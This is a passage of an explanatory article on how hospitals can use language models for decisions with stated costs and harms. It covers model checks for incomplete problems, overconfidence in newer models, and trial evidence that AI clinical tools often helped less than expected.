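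A hospital can combine the designs by having a model first check whether the calculation applies. In the training study, Yamin and colleagues sometimes replaced a cost with irrelevant text. Untrained models giving direct answers correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases, while trained ones did so in at least 85 percent. They then used one trained model to stop incomplete problems and pass the rest to another, which worked out the decision. For five of the six pairs of models, this gave the right result 88 to 99 percent of the time. A similar check could send the patient who refused antibiotics to a doctor.

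Explicit calculation seems better for decisions with few actions and reasonably clear harms, such as a sepsis alarm or a loan decision. In open-ended work such as repairing software, nobody can list every action and outcome, so the model has to make most choices directly under written principles. Developers can still keep a few important decisions outside the model, such as whether to release the code without a full test.

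### Newer models and real patients

Developers have released stronger models since these tests. Mistakes in applying stated losses seem most likely to disappear, since leading models with reasoning already made none on simple problems. These mistakes will still matter to hospitals that run small models on their own computers to keep records private. It is less clear whether overconfidence has faded. Barkan and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On short coding tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

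Making models more capable won't remove the problem of hidden trade-offs. Even perfect medical knowledge would not include how a particular hospital weighs a missed case against a needless treatment, so someone would still have to give the model that information. The hospital should therefore measure the trade-off in the model's decisions again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the reasoning level.

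None of these studies followed patients whose care depended on a model's choices. The triage cases also put the relevant facts in one written description, but real patients leave things out. Staff may also ignore the advice. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trials in which AI tools often helped less than people expected. In one trial with 238 doctors, one of two AI note-writing tools cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 percent, and the other had no statistically significant effect. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits.

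Those tools are older than today's models, and the trial measured time rather than the quality of decisions. But a triage model can also go unused, or its output can take too long to check. A hospital would need a randomised trial to learn whether the model reduces missed emergencies.
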